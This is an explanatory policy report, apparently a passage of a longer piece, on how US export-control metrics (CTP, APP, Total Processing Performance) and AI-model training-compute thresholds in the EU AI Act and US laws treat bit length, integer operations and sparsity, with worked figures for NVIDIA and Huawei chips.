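The word-length problem came from multimedia instructions, which perform several short operations at once. By the early 2000s, even cheap processors had them. CTP calculations had to include these operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) concluded that this overstated the processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

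The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a processor can do either two 64-bit floating-point operations per cycle or four 32-bit ones. The 64-bit operations score 2, and the 32-bit operations score 2.67, a third more. If the processor could do six 32-bit operations per cycle, its score would be 4, twice the 64-bit score, even though it would be no faster at 64-bit scientific calculations.

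CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. Both errors made ordinary computers look closer in performance to the specialized ones that officials most wanted to control.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed in December 2005 to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed the change, and it took effect in US rules in April 2006. The formula is much simpler:

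$$\text{APP} = W_1R_1 + W_2R_2 + \dots + W_nR_n$$

Each R is a processor's peak rate, in trillions per second, for floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. Operations on shorter numbers do not count. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the main licensing threshold was initially 0.75 WT.

The two weights work like assumed utilization rates. The bureau based the 0.9 weight partly on the share of peak performance that vector machines reached on important applications, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines compared. A vector computer therefore crossed the threshold at 0.83 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and any other computer at 2.5 trillion.

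The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide calculates APP for several machines. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, ran at 1.13 GHz and completed 16 operations per cycle, or 18 billion per second, for an APP of 0.0163 WT. An AMD Opteron core ran at 2.6 GHz and completed two operations per cycle, or 5.2 billion per second, for an APP of 0.00156 WT. The Cray processor was about 3.5 times as fast at peak, but its APP was more than 10 times as high. Passing the threshold took 47 of the Cray processors, or 481 Opteron cores in a machine with a proprietary network.

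APP didn't add up the performance of computers joined by standard network equipment such as Ethernet. A cluster of four-core Opteron machines scored 0.00624 WT, the APP of a single machine, however many machines it contained. APP therefore didn't solve the clustering problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that China already had commodity clusters on the TOP500 list, and took them into account when setting the threshold.

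Multimedia instructions didn't qualify a processor for the higher weight either. A processor counted as a vector processor only if it had at least eight registers that each held at least 64 numbers of 64 bits. According to the guide, the multimedia extensions of the time didn't meet this requirement.

APP measured 64-bit scientific computing better than CTP, but it also loosened the controls. Every computer at or below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS fell below the new limit of 0.75 WT, and so did some above the old limit. The bureau expected license applications for these computers to fall by about 90% over six months, or only six applications. The committee that developed the formula included industry representatives, who had an interest in easier exports. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report a more basic objection, that moving from MTOPS to teraflops merely replaced one measure of relative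 speed with another.

CTP remained in US rules after 2006. The bureau moved its formula from the computer section of the control list to the electronics section, where some rules for microprocessors and their technology still used it.

### AI chips under the old formulas

A processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is at shorter word lengths. This made sense when the aim was to restrict exports of computers for scientific simulation. But AI accelerators devote most of their arithmetic circuits to 16-bit and shorter formats, which APP doesn't count.

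The next table treats each of three recent NVIDIA chips as a complete computer. It uses the 0.3 weight for APP because GPUs don't appear to meet the 2006 definition of a vector processor. The last column multiplies the dense FP4 rate by CTP's word-length factor and leaves out the discount for combining units, which would affect all three chips equally. Rates are in trillions of operations per second.

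| Chip | FP64 rate | APP (WT) | Dense FP4 rate | FP4 rate × CTP factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 37 | 11.1 | 9,000 | 3,375 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 13,500 | 5,063 |
| Rubin | 33 | 9.9 | 35,000 | 13,125 |

The B300 matches or beats the B200 in every floating-point format used for AI, but its APP is about 30 times lower and half the original threshold. Rubin's APP is also lower than the B200's, and the H800's would be lower than the H100's because its FP64 is slower.

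CTP would have ranked these chips in a more sensible order for AI. Its word-length factor is also close to some estimates of what short operations contribute to training. Relative to a 16-bit operation, CTP counts an 8-bit one as 0.83, where the earlier estimates from training runs were 0.9 or more, and a 4-bit one as 0.75, where they were 0.45 to 0.8. This is a coincidence, since officials chose the factor decades before anyone trained a model in FP4. But it shows that a weighting can suit one workload and mislead for another, because the high weights for short words that made CTP a poor measure of scientific computing would have been an advantage here.

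The B300's low APP score is accurate for the purpose officials had in 2006, because the chip is slow at 64-bit simulation. APP became inadequate when officials began to worry about AI, which uses lower-precision arithmetic. CTP, by contrast, became misleading because cheap processors had gained fast short-word instructions while scientific computing still depended on 64-bit numbers. In both cases, the formula's weights stayed the same after they had stopped reflecting the capability officials were concerned about. For AI chips, the United States went back to counting short operations with Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by bit length.

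## How does the US export-control score weigh bit length?

The United States uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by bit length, to decide which AI chips need a license for export to China and many other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined TPP that October in 3A090, the Commerce Control List entry for advanced computing chips.

### The formula

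$$\text{TPP} = \sum_{\text{units}} 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the datasheet figure. An A100 performs 312 trillion dense BF16 operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The rate is a theoretical maximum. Exporters use the highest value the manufacturer claims, regardless of utilization. If a chip supports several formats, they calculate a score for each and use the highest. Rates with sparsity don't count. Integer operations count the same as floating-point ones. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second.

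The score uses the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication. The bit length of the running sum doesn't matter, so an FP8 multiply-accumulate with an FP32 sum counts as 8-bit.

Exporters add up the scores of all the processing units on a chip. Taken literally, this requirement could include the H100's ordinary cores, whose 67 trillion FP32 operations per second would add 2,144 to the 15,832 of its Tensor Cores. Officials probably leave them out. A January 2025 rule set an annual limit of 26.9 million TPP, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The limit equals almost exactly 1,700 H100s if only Tensor Cores count, but only about 1,500 if the ordinary cores count too.

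The definition also doesn't mention formats without a single obvious length. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory but 19 in the multiplier. On the A100, which runs TF32 at 156 trillion operations per second, the score is 4,992 at 32 bits and 2,964 at 19 bits, so neither reading raises the chip's highest score. The choice could matter for block-scaled formats such as NVFP4, whose numbers average 4.5 bits with their shared scales. Counting 4.5 bits instead of 4 would raise a B200's score from 36,000 to 40,500. The more natural reading is 4 bits, because the chip multiplies 4-bit elements and applies the scales separately.

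### Why the bureau replaced "bits × TOPS"

Weighting by bit length predates TPP. The first controls on AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), multiplied bit length by TOPS (trillions of operations per second) and already set the limit for the result at 4,800.

The 2022 rule didn't define an operation, and one commenter told the bureau that the industry had no consistent definition either. A chip that performed 200 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second could score 3,200 if each counted as one operation, or 6,400 if each counted as two. Another commenter worried that the rule's mention of bit-manipulation and bitwise operations could cover any data processing. A third pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent calculating speed, and asked for a practical manual or for measures from other entries on the control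 list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security considered writing a guide, as it had for Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), but decided to simplify the formula instead. It worked out the new definition with an advisory committee that includes industry experts.

The 2023 rule also closed a gap by removing a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, whose slower links kept it outside the rule although its TPP matched the H100's. The bureau wrote that it had since learned of uncontrolled chips with nearly comparable ability to train AI models. In one reply to commenters, it said it had kept the transfer-rate test in 3A090, but the revised entry has no such test.

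### Thresholds and performance density

The 2023 rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the kind in modern advanced chips, count toward the area. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
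| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The bureau wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller chips. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of 6.0. If NVIDIA split the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664 at the same density and still be controlled under 3A090.a. If it split the design into four, each would score 1,248 and no longer be controlled under 3A090.a.

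Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needed a license to send a 3A090.a data-center chip to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one. For a 3A090.b data-center chip, the exporter could instead notify the bureau, wait 25 days and ship if officials raised no objection. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

Because there are several thresholds, statements about how far a chip exceeds "the limit" can be confusing. The Institute for Progress describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the thresholds, which is right for the 1,600 threshold, but they exceed the 4,800 threshold by a factor of 3.3.

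### Scores by chip and format

The table multiplies each chip's dense peak by bit length. For the H20, a slower version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, it uses the published rates of 148 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 296 trillion in FP8 and INT8. The 910C's score comes from the Institute for Progress' estimate that the H200, which has the same peaks as the H100, has about 32% more processing power than the 910C. The Ascend 950's score comes from Huawei's roadmap.

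| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | INT8 | TPP (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | – | – | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | – | 2,368 | 2,368 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | about 1,500 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 2,000 | 140,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | – | – | 6,000–12,000 | about 12,000 |
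| Huawei Ascend 950 | – | 8,000 | 8,000 | – | 8,000 |

Each chip from the A100 to the B200 has the same score in every format, apart from small rounding differences for the H100, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The B300 scores 50% more than the B200 solely because its FP4 is faster. Rubin's score more than doubles between BF16 and FP8 and then stays level. Weighting by bits also means that some missing figures don't affect a chip's highest score. The 910C's is about 12,000 whether its unpublished INT8 rate is twice its FP16 rate or no higher than it.

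For training on a B200, a score that stays constant across formats is roughly right. Multiplying the speedups NVIDIA measured on that chip by the estimated training value of each operation implies that an hour of FP8 contributes at least 1.2 times as much as an hour of BF16, and an hour of NVFP4 contributes 0.7 to 1.3 times as much. Software gets much less than the promised speedup from short formats, but each short operation is worth more than its share of bits. The score is roughly right partly by luck, because these two errors offset each other. They may not on Rubin, whose FP8 and FP4 peaks are much higher relative to BF16.

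Counting sparsity would double the H100's score to 31,664 and the H20's to 4,736, which would put the H20 in 3A090.b. The increase would vary more among newer chips. Each chip in the GB200 and GB300 racks has the same sparse FP4 peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second, so both chips would score 80,000, although the GB300 is 50% faster in dense FP4. Rubin's score would rise by only 43%, to 200,000. The dense figure is also closer to what buyers can use, given the small gains from sparsity in Qin's tests.

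### Other tests in the same rulebook

US export rules apply at least four different weights to short operations:

| Test | Operations that count | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TPP (3A090) | Multiply-accumulates of any length | Proportional to bit length |
| 8-TOPS test (3A991.p) | Multiply-accumulates of any length | Equal |
| "Supercomputer" definition | 32-bit and 64-bit | A 64-bit operation counts as two 32-bit ones |
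| APP (4A003) | 64-bit or longer | Zero for anything shorter |

Entry 3A991.p covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. It uses the same multiply-accumulate count as TPP but leaves out bit length, so a chip exactly at the limit could have a TPP of 32 in 4-bit arithmetic or 128 in 16-bit. Leaving out bit length matters little because the limit is so low. An H100 is about 250 times over it in FP8, and the restrictions on 3A991 chips are much lighter.

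The definition of a supercomputer (quoted in KPMG 2022) sets a threshold of 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The two thresholds are equal under bit-length weighting, since 100 × 64 = 200 × 32. But the definition has no threshold for 16-bit or shorter formats, so a cluster of chips that support only those formats can never qualify.

TF32 causes more trouble here than it does for TPP. A GB200 rack reaches 2.88 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and about 5.8 on its ordinary 32-bit cores, so it takes 35 racks to exceed either limit. In TF32 a rack reaches 90, so three would exceed the 32-bit limit if TF32 counted. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" operations, which probably excludes TF32's 19-bit multiplications.

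APP also remains in force. In reply to a commenter, the bureau explained that 3A090 applies to a single chip while APP adds up many. The APP limit was by then 70 weighted teraflops. With the 0.3 weight for non-vector processors, a computer exceeds that limit if it contains seven B200s or 187 B300s. A computer falls under 4A090, the entry for computers with AI chips, if it contains even one chip that meets the 3A090.a limits. The bureau refused a request to exempt computers with only one such chip, because exporters could then ship controlled chips inside larger machines.

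### Designing chips to fit the formula

The H20 shows how closely a maker can fit a chip to the thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 with many of its circuits switched off, so its performance density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. At this TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have put the chip in 3A090.b.

Disabled silicon counts toward the area, so a maker can lower a chip's density by leaving part of the die unused. This is expensive because buyers need 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100, and NVIDIA needs a full-size die for each. The density rule therefore still allowed a compliant chip but made large amounts of compliant computing power cost more.

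Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from 3A090.a. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 performs about 661 trillion FP8 operations per second when it stores running sums in FP16, and half as many with FP32 sums. The higher rate applies, so its TPP is about 5,300, which is too high for the exemption. NVIDIA made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. That card is exempt, although a data-center chip with the same performance density, about 7.7, would fall under 3A090.a.

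Makers can also adjust the mix of formats. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 could perform almost 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 600 trillion 8-bit ones and 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones. Adding the shorter formats at these speeds does not raise its TPP. If each FP4 operation is worth 0.45 to 0.8 of a BF16 operation in training, the chip's FP4 speed would be equivalent to 540 to 960 trillion BF16 operations per second. Chips under the same limit can therefore do more useful computing as developers learn to use short formats, although actual speedups are much smaller than the ratios between these peak speeds. A maker could also lower a chip's score by slowing its fastest format. If NVIDIA limited the B300's FP4 speed to twice its FP8 speed, the chip's TPP would fall from 54,000 to 36,000 without affecting BF16 or FP8 training.

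Using the longer input's bit length can overstate what a chip does. Suppose a chip multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations at 1,000 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 16,000, but averaging the two lengths would give 10,000. The bit-operation count would give 8,000, because it treats a 4-by-16 multiplication as equal to an 8-by-8 one. But the rule prevents a maker from restricting one input of a 16-bit multiplier to 4 bits and reporting the chip as a 4-bit design. It also makes no difference to the score of a chip that runs mixed multiplications no faster than multiplications in the longer format. A Hopper chip that stores weights in FP4 but converts them to FP8 before multiplying is correctly scored at 8 bits.

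TPP relies on what the designer says about the chip. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* changed 3A090.a to address this. Factories must now presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centers, unless the designer is approved or authorized or the factory can overcome the presumption in another permitted way.

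### Memory bandwidth

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a language model. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the H100 reads 3,350. With a 70-gigabyte model and a single user, the H20 can therefore generate at most 57 tokens per second, and the H100 at most 48. The H20 is up to 19% faster at this task, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's.

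The advantage disappears when the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic, as in training, processing long prompts or serving many users at once. So TPP is a better measure for training advanced AI models, the 2023 rule's stated concern, than for running them.

In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had begun requiring a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. This changed which chips needed a license without changing the TPP formula.

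The Institute for Progress objects more broadly that a single chip's performance has limited strategic relevance when buyers can connect many chips, and that performance per dollar matters more. It estimates that the H200 offers 70% of the B300's FP8 performance per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so the 70% falls to 23% if developers can make full use of FP4. If performance is measured by TPP, the figure is 47%. However, price would be an awkward basis for a legal threshold because chipmakers can change it at any time.

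### Adding up TPP across many chips

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended TPP from single chips to national and company totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to regulate the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and the most advanced AI models.

The rule included an exemption for small buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year, from all exporters combined, without a license, unless it was located or headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That limit allowed 1,699 H100s, 747 B200s or 498 B300s, and would allow only 192 Rubins.

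Other parts of the rule used TPP in the same way. JD Supra reports that for some transactions above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the bureau had to receive the buyer's certification before the first shipment. The rule also set TPP allocations for individual countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, but didn't rescind it. This caused confusion, partly because the rule had moved some older requirements to a different section. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that exporters asked whether the November 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in China still applied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did. In August 2026, the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still referred to the country allocations and required applicants to report the total TPP of each item. The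 bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced it.

### H200 exports to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a license, and the change applies only to direct exports from the United States.

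| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The bureau names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's score. The bandwidth limit partly addresses the weakness the H20 exposed, but it only affects how the bureau reviews an application and does not create a license requirement for chips with a low TPP.

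A chip's speed at four-bit arithmetic can determine whether it stays under the limit. Press reports described the B30A, which President Trump refused to let NVIDIA sell to China in 2025, as half of a B300. Half of a B300 would score 18,000 in BF16 and FP8 but 27,000 in FP4, with a bandwidth of about 4,000. Only the FP4 score would put it over the limit. NVIDIA could bring the chip under the limit by slowing FP4, but the bureau intended the policy for chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

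Exporters must also show that the total TPP of a product sent to China is no more than 50% of the total shipped to American customers. Bit length has no effect here, because both totals count the same product and every unit has the same TPP. If American customers had received a million H200s, the limit would be 500,000, or 7.9 billion TPP. The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that unlimited H200 exports would shrink the American lead in compute from chips made in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's total.

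An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment and confirm the stated TPP and memory bandwidth. TPP is hard to confirm because it is a theoretical peak, and a laboratory can only measure the speed that its software reaches, so a slow result doesn't prove that the peak is low.

The policy leaves the final decision to officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

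### The remote-access limit of November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent controlled chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to export advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers linked to work as a single unit count as one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies.

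The table shows how many chips fit within 12 million TPP and their combined dense peaks in petaFLOP/s:

| Chip | Number of chips | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 749 | 1,498 | – |
| B200 | 333 | 749 | 1,499 | 2,997 |
| B300 | 222 | 500 | 999 | 2,997 |
| Rubin | 85 | 340 | 1,488 | 2,975 |

Under the same limit on total score, a customer that trains in BF16 or FP8 gets a third less peak throughput from B300s than from B200s, because each B300's score reflects FP4 speed that the customer doesn't use. Compared with B200s, Rubin gives a BF16 user less than half the peak throughput and an FP8 user almost the same.

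The limit restricts computing speed, not total computation. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, with a combined 32.4 million TPP. The same number of chip-hours would take about 147 days on 757 H800s, which are just within the new limit.

The rule also introduced license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12-million limit and the method of adding up linked data centers.

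## How do training-compute thresholds treat precision and sparsity?

Export controls weight a chip's speed by bit length. Laws aimed at AI models instead count the operations in a training run, and none of the thresholds below adjusts that count for bit length. The European Commission says all operations count equally. American lawmakers and officials have mostly written "operations" without mentioning precision.

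### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 3(67) defines such an operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which it describes as typically represented by a fixed-precision integer scaled by a power of a fixed base. The definition sets no minimum bit width, so an FP4 multiplication counts the same as an FP64 one.

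Taken literally, the definition covers more than people count in practice. It includes assignments, which store values, so writing a rounded weight to memory would add to the total. The Commission's own formula for dense language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, omits such steps.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision" (paragraph 125). This applies whether a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) estimates compute from the model or from the hardware.

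The guidelines' hardware formula doesn't specify which precision to use for peak performance. The Commission's worked examples use 300 trillion operations per second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100. These are the chips' dense 16-bit peaks, with the A100 figure rounded, although the Commission never labels them as such.

The choice of peak throughput matters if a provider takes a utilization figure from another source instead of measuring it. At 50% utilization, which the Commission assumes in its examples, an H100 run reaches 10²⁵ operations after 5.6 million chip-hours with the BF16 peak, 2.8 million with the dense FP8 peak and 1.4 million with the sparse FP8 peak.

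For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission tells providers to average the chips' peak performance, weighted by the number of each type. It gives no such instruction for a run with several number formats, such as one that switches from NVFP4 to BF16 near the end. If the number of chips changes during a run, the guidelines let providers split the run into periods, and the same method would work for a change of format.

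Equal counting also affects work outside the main training run. Providers have to count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and developers often run models in low precision. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes about 10²⁴ operations. If the model runs in FP4, equal counting includes all of them, whereas weighting by bit length would reduce the total to the equivalent of 2.5 × 10²³ BF16 operations.

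A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 and the modification takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ in FP4. The modification is 40% of the original when all operations count equally, which is over the limit, but would be 10% if operations were weighted by bit length.

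The guidelines don't mention structured sparsity. Their model-based method estimates "the number of operations performed", which suggests leaving out multiplications that the chip skips. The hardware-based method could still count them if the provider used the chip's peak throughput with sparsity.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can request documentation and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that providers can be fined up to 3% of global turnover for ignoring requests for information. Since providers are supposed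 to document the assumptions behind their estimates, the AI Office could presumably ask which peak and number format they used.

### Integer arithmetic under the AI Act

In an INT8 matrix multiplication, the inputs are integers and the running sum is usually a 32-bit integer. When it is, the multiplications and additions aren't floating-point operations, so on a literal reading they don't count toward the 10²⁵ threshold. Paragraph 125 doesn't clearly resolve this, because "all operations" could include integer ones, but the rest of the sentence is about floating-point precision.

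There are good arguments for counting integer operations anyway. The Act sets its limit on the "amount of computation", measured in floating-point operations, so one could treat the FLOP as a unit that also applies to integer work. The Commission also tells providers to account, as a general rule, for all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and an INT8 multiplication in training contributes in the same way as an FP8 one.

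The literal reading would also make an odd distinction between integer formats. MXINT8, an 8-bit integer format in the same industry standard as MXFP4, gives each block of integers a shared power-of-two scale. Each value is therefore an integer scaled by a power of two, which fits the Act's description of a floating-point number. Ordinary INT8 fits it less well because its scale can be any real number, although the multiplications are the same.

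Whether integer operations count is more likely to matter for generated data than for the main training run. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ BF16 operations and uses another 10²⁴ INT8 operations to generate private training data. Counting the INT8 operations brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold, while excluding them keeps it below.

Training with integers to avoid the threshold would be slow on NVIDIA's newest chips, since the B300 runs INT8 at about 1/70 of its dense FP4 rate. It would be more practical on an H100 or B200, which run INT8 as fast as FP8. Staying under the threshold wouldn't guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Annex XIII of the Act lets it judge computation by the cost, duration or energy use of training instead of a FLOP count.

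The European Commission doesn't appear to have settled the question since. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines repeats the thresholds without mentioning integers, precision or sparsity. In a longer list of answers, the Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute "in floating point operations" and refers them to the annex of the guidelines. Until the Commission or the court decides, counting integer operations one for one is the safer choice for a provider near the limit.

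### The United States

American texts avoid the integer problem by naming integer operations or using a broader term. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The order didn't mention precision or sparsity. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require this reporting regularly. The proposal used the term "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples, and specified that a cluster's speed meant its speed "without sparsity". It didn't add those words to the 10²⁶-operation threshold for training runs. The bureau had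 not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

The proposal removed one ambiguity from the cluster threshold by excluding sparsity, but left a larger one by not specifying a precision. The table shows how many chips are needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. For the last three chips, it uses the rates for NVIDIA's rack systems.

| Chip | Dense BF16 | Fastest dense format | Fastest sparse format |
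|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 (FP8) | 25,000 (FP8) |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 10,000 (FP4) | 5,000 (FP4) |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 6,700 (FP4) | 5,000 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 2,900 (FP4) | 2,000 (FP4) |

A "theoretical maximum" most naturally means the rate in the fastest format, so about 40 Rubin racks would have met the proposed threshold. A company could have argued that the maximum was for AI training and that it didn't train in FP4. That argument would be weaker now that NVIDIA labels Rubin's dense FP4 rate as its training rate.

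The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, set another threshold. Its entry 4E091 controlled exports of unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ "operations", which it defined as mathematical operations used for pre-training and any later training. The same rule limited chip exports by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which weights operations by bit length. An FP4 operation counted as a quarter of a BF16 operation in a chip's TPP, but the two counted equally toward the model threshold.

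The entry has no explicit rule on precision or sparsity, but its technical notes bear on both. In an example layer with N weights, a forward pass takes N multiply-accumulates, "or (assuming floating point arithmetic) 2N FLOP". The parenthetical suggests that the bureau expected some training to use integers, but it leaves unclear whether an integer multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two. An integer run's total could therefore be either 3 or 6 times parameters times tokens.

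Under the notes, exporters should also count the operations required for each training step "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The example suggests that a 2:4 sparse run should still count at the lower total, because the example counts learned parameters and a weight that software fixes at zero isn't learned. One could argue for the full dense total on the grounds that skipping zeros is an implementation detail.

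Precision could also have affected an exemption in the entry. The exemption covered models trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. The bureau didn't explain whether "efficient" meant fewer operations or lower cost. If FP4 training were cheaper than BF16 but needed 30% more operations, judging efficiency by cost rather than by operations would raise the exemption limit by 30%.

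Exporters never had to resolve these questions, because the bureau announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In February 2026, it sent a final rule to the White House for review. This rule was expected to rescind parts of the framework, but the bureau withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded in May that the framework was still legally in effect despite the policy of not enforcing it. The bureau formally rescinded the framework that November, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

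State laws now set the main American thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law doesn't mention precision or sparsity, but it directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

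The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 counted "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. Governor Hochul signed it that December under an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's wording for the 10²⁶ threshold. It does not mention precision or sparsity either.

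Neither state law assigns weights to operations, so the plain reading of both is that each operation counts as one. A developer that wanted to count an FP8 operation as half would have to find a basis for doing so outside the statute.

### The recommendations behind the rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, recommended equal counting before the Commission adopted it. Its brief *Measuring Training Compute* proposed that "any numerical operation be counted the same regardless of precision", explicitly including integer operations. The Forum argued that the number of operations is the main driver of capabilities, but acknowledged that the underlying workload can differ with precision. It cited expert consensus but no experiments.

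The Forum's advice on hardware estimates is less careful. It describes multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak operations, without mentioning utilization or the precision of the peak. For DeepSeek-V3, this method would give a total just under the EU threshold using the BF16 peak and almost twice the threshold using the FP8 peak. The Forum suggests that companies may use the hardware method for a first assessment, so the choice of peak could decide whether a model seems to need a closer look.

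The Forum doesn't mention structured sparsity, but it excludes operations that developers repeat only to save memory, because repeating them adds nothing to the model's capability. It would be strange to exclude those operations, which the chip performs, and count multiplications that it skips.

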